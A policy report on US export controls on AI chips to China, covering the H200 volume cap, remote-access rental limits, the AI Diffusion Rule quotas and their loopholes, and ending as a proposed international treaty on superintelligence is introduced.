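Exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence. Officials used to apply a presumption of denial and normally refused applications. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies comfortably, at 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that the rule names, only just qualifies, with a commonly cited TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit.

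The exporter must certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay within the 50% cap. It must also certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Military and intelligence users must not get the chips or connect to them remotely, and the exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and secure its buildings. An independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment before export, though it can test a sample.

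The easier licensing route covers only chips shipped from the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must pass through the country first to qualify. This lets the laboratory test the chips and the government collect a 25% import tariff. CNAS describes the tariff as effectively an export fee, structured as an import tariff because the US constitution restricts taxes on exports. Exports to Chinese-owned data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial.

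The cap is a condition for case-by-case review. An application that exceeds it faces the usual presumption of denial, which officials can override. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy because the administration can change it or approve larger exports at any time.

### How the cap works

The rule's introduction expresses the cap in units shipped, while the binding text uses aggregate TPP. For a single product they come to the same thing, because every unit has the same TPP:

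most that China can receive = 0.5 × units shipped to US customers for use in the US

The US total runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the country to the date of the licence application. If American customers buy more H200s later, a new application can include them, so every two chips sold in the United States allow one more for China. Nvidia could raise the cap by selling leftover H200s cheaply at home. The total never falls, even if American companies scrap all their H200s, because the rule counts shipments rather than chips in use.

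Each product has its own cap. The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so changing any of these makes it a different product with its own sales record. A chip that Nvidia designs only for China has no US sales, so its cap, which is half of US sales, is zero. The cap therefore prevents Nvidia from selling a China-only chip as it did with the H800, at least if the chip needs a licence.

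Each chip model has its own cap, so an exporter can't use an unfilled allowance for one model to ship more of another. The H100 and several older AMD chips also meet both technical conditions, which raises the total that could be shipped. CNAS estimates that China could receive computing power equal to 2.3 million H200s if the United States licensed every eligible chip up to its cap. But it expects licences only for the H200 and MI325X, because the tariff covers only those two.

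The cap limits how much computing power a buyer can get by ordering more H200s, which a per-chip limit can't do. But it doesn't cover chips that China already has, chips it makes itself, or chips too weak to need a licence, so it doesn't limit the country's total computing power.

### How many H200s the cap allows

Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales by country, so outside estimates start from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) and CNAS both assume that about half were H200s, then estimate how many stayed in the United States. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes US sales alone were about 2 million.

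| Estimate | H200s sold worldwide | Share used in the US | Cap on H200s for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | about 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
| McGuire | not given | not given | about 1 million |

The estimates are close, but they aren't independent because they share much of the same data. The Institute for Progress adds about 29,600 MI325Xs and considers one million chips of both types a likely upper limit.

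Its lower figure gives the following totals in aggregate TPP:

US shipments: 1,575,000 × 15,832 = 24.9 billion

cap for China: 0.5 × 24.9 billion = 12.5 billion

Matching the total TPP allowed under the H200 cap would take about 5.3 million H20s but only about 208,000 GB300s. The GB300 is the version of the B300 for Nvidia's large racks and has a TPP of 60,000. A cap on the number of chips therefore limits total TPP only if each chip's performance is also limited. McGuire's main worry about the rule as a precedent is that the administration could later apply the same formula to newer chips. He estimates that half of US GB300 sales would be 2.5 million chips. Their total TPP would be 150 billion, or 12 times the H200 cap.

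The H200 cap is proportional to American purchases, but sales are now so low that it is nearly fixed. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected the cap to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first and then level off. Growth at that rate would require American customers to buy 300,000 eligible chips every quarter. But the Institute for Progress reports that worldwide sales of H100s and H200s, excluding China, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American data centres, the cap would have risen by only 11,500.

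A fixed cap on H200 shipments to China works in favour of the United States. CNAS notes that American computing power has been growing about threefold a year, so the computing power of the same number of H200s would steadily shrink relative to it.

### Do H200s for China cost American buyers stronger chips?

The Institute for Progress argues that making H200s for China takes scarce parts away from better chips. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. If memory suppliers can't make any more, 100,000 H200s use up the 600,000 stacks that 75,000 B200s would need. The loss compared with the gain is:

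(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) = 1.7

American customers therefore lose 1.7 units of TPP for every unit that China gains. The institute estimates the loss at nearly two units for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and almost 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200.

There is strong evidence that chipmaking capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are scarce. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said that demand for its 3-nanometre capacity was three times the supply. The H200 uses an older process, but TSMC's advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, and TSMC has been converting older lines to newer ones. All three large HBM makers had sold their 2026 output in advance. In early March 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips, which suggests that the two compete for capacity.

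The institute notes that 1.7 is a maximum because it is based on a completely fixed supply of memory. The ratio also depends on which part is scarcest and what the buyer needs. An H200 has one large processor die and a B200 has two, so if dies were the bottleneck, two H200s would displace one B200 and the loss would be about 1.1 times the gain. If memory is the bottleneck but the buyer cares about memory bandwidth, the loss is 1.25 times the gain.

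The argument applies to new production, and Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Without making any more, it could have supplied all but 87,500 of the chips allowed under the institute's estimated cap. Making the remainder would have deprived American buyers of up to about 66,000 B200s, with a total TPP of 2.4 billion, while China would have gained 12.5 billion from shipments up to the cap. Nvidia actually made another 250,000 H200s between January and early March. On the institute's assumptions, that used enough memory for 187,500 B200s, with a total TPP of about 6.8 billion.

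Selling old stock to China could still hurt American buyers if they wanted it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Few customers were buying new H200s, but the typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. Chinese customers were reportedly offered the chip at $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 in American online shops, although large American buyers negotiate private discounts. The institute wants officials to ask exporters for those prices and for their order books, and to ask TSMC and the memory makers what else they would produce.

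### The dispute over the rule

McGuire argues that the rule is self-defeating. If officials took the supply certificates literally, they would have to refuse most or all exports, because almost any new H200 uses parts that could go towards an American order. The conditions would protect very little if officials read the certificates loosely. He recommends banning all AI chip exports to China.

Whether the cap is very large, as he says, depends partly on how many chips China makes. He calculates that a million H200s would add 250% to the computing power that China would otherwise install in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei alone makes 880,000, as Epoch AI later estimated, the H200s would add at most 114%, which is still a large increase from a single product.

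The rule's conditions on use are harder to enforce than its 50% cap. IAPS points out that the Bureau has almost no power over an H200 once it is in China, and a customer that has already received hundreds of thousands may not care about losing future licences. McGuire doubts that Alibaba or Tencent could keep China's military away from their cloud services. The supply certificates are also hard to check, since a chip factory has no reason to tell the Bureau how it divides its capacity. The cap is easy to administer by comparison, because Nvidia knows how many H200s it has shipped to each country and officials can compare its figures with customs records.

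The administration defends the rule as a way to allow chip sales to China under controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to the rule's text, its conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap serves that aim reasonably well as long as it applies to old chips, because American companies are buying much stronger ones. The same formula would do much less to preserve the American lead if it applied to current chips.

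Accounts differ on how carefully officials applied the conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

### Licences from Washington, restrictions from Beijing

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. By 11 May the Bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs in 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), which used data from a House of Representatives committee. The exporters had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

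About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. The Standard reported in May that each could buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 75,000 H200s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. The committee's data show 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, so a group of companies could apparently get more than one allowance. Tencent was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in June, after the approvals.

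No approved chip had reached a customer by mid-May. Beijing had been sending mixed signals since January, when customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s couldn't enter the country and the government told companies to buy them only when necessary. Later that month, Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had permission to buy over 400,000. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that the Chinese government still wasn't letting companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones. Beijing also worried that someone might tamper with the chips because they were routed through the United States.

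By July, Chinese officials were reportedly ready to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but companies were to favor Chinese chips for running models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. In early November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

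Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In August, it had told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China that quarter. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 H200s, but the total covers every licensed Hopper product and Nvidia didn't give a separate figure for the H200, according to Financial Express.

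On 17 November interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, and the government had announced new restrictions on remote access to chips on 16 November. The rule remained in force. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the H200 policy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

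### Which limit set the number

The number of H200s that Chinese companies could actually use depended on the tightest of several limits.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in US licence applications (H200 and MI325X) | over 3.4 million |
| Estimated cap (H200 and MI325X) | 817,000 to 1 million |
| Licensed by 11 May (H200 and MI325X) | 879,868 |
| Beijing's approvals, as reported in January | over 400,000 |
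| Beijing's approvals, as reported in July | possibly under 200,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October, if all were H200s at $27,000 | about 89,000 |

Beijing's limit was by far the tightest. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, or prices would not have been so high. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, while 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong.

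The cap may still have affected the number of licences. Officials approved only about a quarter of the chips that exporters requested, and the total fell within the range of outside estimates for the cap. That could be a coincidence, because ten customers with 75,000 chips each would come to 750,000 regardless of American sales, and some of the licences were for Chinese companies' operations outside China, which the cap doesn't cover. The Bureau hasn't published the US sales figures needed to settle the question.

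IAPS treats Hong Kong as part of the China policy, so the chips that Nvidia shipped there under licence would probably count towards the cap, even though no mainland company could use them. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, 600,000 chips would already fill about three-quarters of the H200 allowance. If Beijing let them in, Chinese companies could quickly approach the American limit, and Washington would then have to decide whether to enforce it.

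Until that happens, the episode is poor evidence about whether a volume cap holds under pressure, but it is an example of buyers turning to products outside a cap. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. A chip that needs no licence must have a TPP below 4,800, so three million of them could provide at most 14.4 billion. If the cards came close to that limit, the order would exceed the 12.5 billion that the cap allows in H200s. No American rule limits how many such cards a company can buy.

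## US limits on the total compute a customer may use

The H200 rule caps how many chips exporters may ship to China, but not how much computing power a Chinese company may use. Three other US rules come closer to limiting that use. A 2022 rule restricts supplies for supercomputers. A January 2025 rule would have given most countries a quota of chips. A November 2026 rule limits the computing power that foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

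### The supercomputer control

In October 2022, in the same rule as the interconnect test, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for chips and other goods that an exporter knows will go into a supercomputer in China. It later extended the requirement to Macau and to other places under a US arms embargo. The definition of a supercomputer, which came up in the dispute over the H20, combines speed with volume:

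at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet

Simulations of nuclear explosions or missile flight need 64-bit or 32-bit numbers. AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the definition measures a system's AI performance only indirectly. At commonly cited peak speeds, about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit and about 4,500 H20s reach the 32-bit limit. The H100s have a total TPP of 24 million and the H20s 11 million. The control therefore begins at a lower level of AI performance for the H20, because Nvidia cut that chip's ordinary 32-bit speed much less than its TPP.

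The control applies to the whole system and covers many chips that are too weak to fall under entry 3A090. A buyer therefore can't avoid it by using more of these chips, as it could avoid a per-chip limit.

The buyer can avoid it by using more space. Dividing the speed limit by the volume gives a density:

200,000 trillion operations a second ÷ 41,600 cubic feet = 4.8 trillion per cubic foot

In the layout IFP used for its H20 calculation, each chip takes up about 5.7 cubic feet, including its share of the aisles. An H20 performs 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or 7.8 trillion per cubic foot. If the operator gave each chip 1.65 times as much room, no part of the building would meet the definition, however many chips the building held. If officials counted the H20's faster, shortened 32-bit format instead, each chip would need about 2.7 times the original room. The cables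 would be longer and the building more expensive, but the chips could still train one model together.

Exporters must also know what the buyer intends to build. An order for 4,000 chips doesn't show whether the customer will install them together, divide them among ten cities or add them to 4,000 chips from another supplier.

### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious US attempt to control total compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

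The rule required a licence to export the most powerful chips, those in entry 3A090.a, to any country. Exporters could generally use an exception to supply companies based in 18 close partners, including Taiwan, because these partners posed little concern. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely unable to buy the chips. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Brazil, received an allocation measured in total processing performance (TPP), combined across chips.

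| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count towards a country's allocation. Thirty customers each buying the annual limit of 26.9 million would have received more in one year than the country's three-year allocation. A large buyer could therefore have tried to split its order among companies that seemed unrelated, just as a designer can split one strong chip into several weak ones.

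American and allied cloud companies could apply for a broader approval that covered data centres in many countries. An approved company based in the allied group could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes US trade rules, also required the company to tell the Bureau 60 days before it moved chips between countries. The company had to count chips owned by its parent and subsidiaries in its total.

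The country quotas limited only the strong chips in 3A090.a, not total compute. Exporters had to state the aggregate TPP of each item on their licence applications, according to the instructions on CustomsMobile, but the rule set no limit on uncontrolled chips. About 334,000 uncontrolled chips of the H20's strength would have matched a country's allocation.

Companies never had to comply with the quotas. Nvidia and other American suppliers opposed them, as did the governments of several countries that had been given one. China's commerce ministry objected that the United States was interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

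### Renting chips that China can't import

While the quotas sat unenforced, Chinese companies rented chips abroad with the computing power of about a million H100s, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule didn't expressly require a licence when a Chinese company rented time on someone else's chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

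The November 2026 rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations to restrict these rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others besides China, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

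The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies. It appears not to cover those inside the United States, because US export law applies to goods that leave the country or that are transferred or put to a different use abroad.

Officials review applications case by case and can approve any amount of computing power above the 12 million threshold, so no Chinese company has a fixed maximum.

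The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the Bureau's example of a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. The customer's computing power then counts as if the Chinese company had rented it. The same applies if the customer helps to train such models or provides models to a Chinese company. That last case could cover ordinary business, such as a Singaporean developer selling a firm in Shenzhen access to its model.

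### What fits under 12 million TPP

The 2026 threshold is 45% of what the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer in most countries buy each year without a licence. But the threshold applies to the computing power available to Chinese companies at one time, while the 2025 limit applied to yearly deliveries, so a customer could have added to its stock every year.

The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within 12 million TPP. One more chip of any type would exceed it.

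| Chip | Number | Combined 16-bit speed | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 0.75 exaflops | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 0.75 exaflops | 3,600 TB/s |
| B200 | 333 | 0.75 exaflops | 2,700 TB/s |
| B300 | 222 | 0.50 exaflops | 1,800 TB/s |
| Chip of H20 strength | 5,067 | 0.75 exaflops | 20,300 TB/s |

The B300 does worst because its TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. A customer that trains at 16 bits gets a third less speed from the permitted number of B300s than from the permitted number of B200s. A customer that mainly runs finished models would do better with H200s, because the permitted number of them has twice the total memory bandwidth of the permitted number of B300s. Like a limit on each chip's TPP, a cap on total TPP ignores memory, so it favours chips with high bandwidth relative to their speed. Even if H20-strength chips counted towards the threshold, the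 permitted number of them would have eight times the total bandwidth of the permitted number of H100s.

757 H100s are few for a company that wants to train a leading model. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek-V3's main training took 2,664,000 H800 hours, and if H100s worked at the same speed, 757 of them could repeat it in about 147 days. A customer could therefore stay within the threshold and still train a model that matched the best American ones in late 2024.

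The limit also leaves room for a substantial commercial service. In the published test of DeepSeek-R1 on H100s, each chip generating answers served 128 users at once. At that rate, 757 chips could generate answers for about 97,000 people at once, although a real service would need some of the chips to process prompts.

The limit applies to capacity at one time, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips. A company can rent 757 H100s for a year, a total of 6.6 million chip hours, without its supplier needing a licence. Renting 5,000 for a week exceeds the threshold, even though it provides only 840,000 chip hours.

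The Bureau's explanation does not make entirely clear whose usage the data centre must add together. In one place it refers to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, but each company's is only 1.6 million. The supplier needs a licence if the threshold applies to the total for all such customers, but not if it applies to each company separately.

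### Several buildings as one data centre

The rule combines linked data centres, so a data-centre company can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. The link can be digital, so the sites don't need a private cable and can be in different countries.

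Unlinked sites count separately toward the threshold, so a Chinese company could rent just under it from one operator in Malaysia, another in Japan and a third in Germany. Replacing all the computing power that ChinaTalk believes Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 1,350 such sites. That is impractical for the industry, but 10 or 20 would be useful to a single company.

The linked-sites provision should restrict large training runs more effectively than services for users. Ordinary training requires constant communication between chips, so the operators would have to link their sites, and their compute totals would then be added together. A company that runs a finished model can put a complete copy at each site and send each user to the nearest one, because the copies don't need to exchange data while they generate responses.

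It is still uncertain when sites would be counted together. If a Chinese company used its own software to direct users among sites owned by different operators, the sites would in one sense share a workload, but the operators might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments. It also suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest.

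### Whether weaker chips count

A data centre that contains only chips below the 3A090 thresholds does not appear to be covered. The new control applies only to chips in 3A090 (excluding the separate HBM paragraph), computers in 4A090, related items, and the associated software and technology. A supplier of weaker chips ships none of the covered hardware, so it could sell a Malaysian data centre 5,100 chips of H20 strength, or 51,000, and the data centre could rent them all to one Chinese company.

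It is unclear whether weaker chips count towards the 12 million when a data centre also has stronger ones. The Bureau's explanation supports both readings. It refers to a significant volume of "computing power", which could come from any chip, but also to access to significant volumes of "advanced SI semiconductors". (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The old 25% limit for cloud companies explicitly counted only chips at or above 3A090.a, so the Bureau has spelled out such a restriction before, but that doesn't establish what it meant this time.

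Suppose a data centre provides a Chinese company with 500 H100s and 2,000 chips of H20 strength:

H100s: 500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million

weaker chips: 2,000 × 2,368 = 4.7 million

If all the chips count, the total is 12.7 million and the data centre's next shipment of H100s needs a licence. If only the stronger chips count, the company can add another 257 H100s and any number of weaker chips. It could then use the H100s to process prompts and the weaker chips to generate answers, which suits both types.

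Counting every chip would close that gap, but it would also mean that a data centre free to operate 5,100 weak chips could not buy a single H100 for the same customers unless the supplier had a licence for that chip.

The supercomputer control applies to machines in China and other embargoed places, so neither of the two rules covers weak chips in a third country. The Bureau can still notify a supplier individually that certain items pose too great a risk of restricted use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It used such a notice to stop H20 sales to China in April 2025, but to restrict weak chips this way, it would have to identify the suppliers and shipments one at a time.

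Large numbers of weaker chips abroad are an obvious alternative for a Chinese company that can't get a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered three million RTX Pro 5500 cards in October 2026, which shows that suppliers can provide such chips in quantity.

### The separate 50% test

The November rule also reinterprets the 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau now says this phrase covers chips that such a company buys directly or indirectly, as well as chips for a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user is such a company. "Primary" means using more than 50% of the total compute. Unlike § 744.24, which is based on the amount of compute, this test is based on the customer's share of the data centre's total.

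| Data centre | Chips used by Chinese company | TPP used | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 | 4.7 million | 75% | no | yes |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,500 | 23.7 million | 75% | yes | yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 1% | yes | no |
| 100,000 H100s | 700 | 11.1 million | 0.7% | no | no |

A small data centre built for a Chinese customer can need a licence even if it falls far below the threshold of 12 million TPP. A very large data centre can exceed that threshold while devoting only 1% of its chips to Chinese customers.

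The Bureau says the 50% test clarifies what the law has meant since 2023. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Some operators may therefore have violated it for three years while believing that rentals were legal.

### Services that already exist

Data centres that were providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies before publication have 90 days to get a licence, or "face future export restrictions". The period began on 19 November 2026 and ends on 17 February 2027. Operators must receive the licence by then, not just apply for it. Nvidia said reviews of its H200 applications took more than half a year, so 90 days could be too short if many operators apply at once.

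The rule can also affect chips that arrived lawfully years ago. An operator that starts using them for a restricted customer above the threshold needs permission for the change of use, even if it bought them second-hand. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. Chips inside a foreign-made server remain under US control because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

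Recommender systems, which rank or filter products, posts and videos based on users' past behavior, are exempt. They are a large part of the work that companies such as ByteDance do outside China. To qualify, the computers must be used only for this purpose, and the supplier must file an online report. The exemption doesn't cover recommenders that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

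The exemption lets social media and shopping services continue, but it makes the rule harder to enforce because the same H100 can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. The exemption may also become less useful to the companies it was meant for, as developers add generative models to systems that choose or describe what users see.

### The information a total cap requires

A supplier can apply a per-chip limit by reading the chip's data sheet. The result is the same for every customer and doesn't change after the sale. To apply a cap on total compute, the supplier or the government has to know who is using the chips, where the chips are and how many others the same customer can access, all of which can change at any time.

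Ownership is difficult to determine because the company that signs the contract may not be the one that benefits. A Singaporean firm could have a parent in the Cayman Islands and an ultimate parent in Beijing. A legally independent firm could still take instructions from a Chinese one, so the rule covers direct and indirect control as well as ownership. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised exporters in June to trace customers to their ultimate owners.

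The November rule also requires suppliers to get enough information about the checks that a data centre makes on its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so there may be several companies between it and the person who logs in to use the chips.

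*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Singapore-based Megaspeed, then a major Nvidia customer, had helped to provide restricted chips to China. A supplier that relied on Megaspeed's own account of its customers would have had little chance of finding out if that account was false.

Location also matters because someone could move chips from Malaysia to China, or connect two data centres that were separate when the supplier checked them. The rule's new licence requirement for five countries helps because officials can review most shipments to the places where they think diversion is most likely. American-owned recipients are exempt but must report every month. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

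Power records would reveal large data centres but not rentals near the threshold. With their servers, 757 H100s use about one megawatt, or 1% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. An operator could switch that much capacity from a Japanese customer to a Chinese one without visibly changing the site's electricity use. Chips that reported their exact position would not reveal the switch either, because they would still be in Malaysia.

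What customers use the compute for is the hardest thing to observe. Contracts and access records can show which company logged in, but not always what it was computing or for whom. To tell an exempt recommender system from a language model, an operator may need to inspect the customer's software or data, which customers usually want to keep private. US officials have no routine access to these records at foreign data centres.

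The Bureau therefore depends on operators wanting more American chips. A company that already has all the chips it needs can take more risks than one that plans to expand, because it has less to lose if Washington cuts off its supply. The Bureau also threatens import restrictions and stricter chip licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. These threats give those governments a reason to make their own checks, but could damage relations with countries whose cooperation the rule needs, such as Singapore and Brazil.

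Despite these problems, the cap could still reduce rentals considerably. Large cloud companies keep customer records, publish accounts and employ lawyers, so they are likely to seek a licence or turn away business well before a customer reaches the threshold. Small resellers are the most likely to evade the rule, but they usually can't provide the many thousands of connected chips that a leading training run needs.

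### The arguments for and against the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) defends the restriction as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Under this reasoning, a company that can't legally import 10,000 advanced chips shouldn't be able to rent 10,000 in another country. According to the rule's text, this computing power could help to develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation.

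This reasoning fits the purpose of the chip controls. Chips in Johor can train a model about as well as chips in Shanghai, apart from the time needed to transfer the data. But the United States can cut off rented chips more easily than exported ones, because a foreign operator can close a customer's account, and nobody can recall an H200 once it is in China. Some American officials might therefore prefer Chinese companies to rent chips rather than own them, and case-by-case licences leave that option open.

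Lawyers who advise the industry question whether the Bureau has the authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more power from Congress. The government can reply that § 744.24 regulates what suppliers and operators do with American chips, not the rental service itself. That argument seems stronger for new shipments than for chips a foreign company has owned for years.

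The retroactive part has attracted the sharpest criticism. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. In June 2026 the Bureau said its new guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators acting within the rules to stop using their chips. Five months later it told companies that serving a mainly Chinese customer could have been illegal since 2023. An operator that read "for an entity" more narrowly had good reason to be surprised, particularly since the phrase doesn't mention remote users or a 50% share.

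One practical objection is the significant new compliance burden that Holland & Knight describes for chip designers, factories, exporters, data centres and cloud companies. A small foreign data centre may decide that checking every customer's owners costs more than American chips are worth. It could then turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which plans to offer Ascend 950 clusters outside China. Huawei can't currently meet demand at home, so for now it could take only a small part of that market.

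China complained that the AI Diffusion Rule interfered in other countries' trade with China. That complaint applies even more strongly to the new rule, which can require a Malaysian company to get US permission before serving a Chinese customer from a data center in Malaysia. The US response is that the data center contains American technology, which was supplied under conditions.

The Trump administration itself seems to have been divided. In its announcement, the Bureau said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

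The rule took effect immediately as an interim measure, but officials could still revise it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. (Some law firms give 18 January, which is 60 days after publication but a public holiday.) As of 1 December, the pressure in Washington was mostly for stricter controls. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had led members of both parties to seek new investigations and tighter chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Democrats, who had promised closer oversight of Nvidia, were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

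## A proposed treaty limit on clusters counted in H100-equivalents

The November 2026 rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent but puts no limit on American ones. A treaty would have to bind both countries, whose companies own very different chips. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban its development and monitor most AI chips, but acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

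### What the draft would monitor and ban

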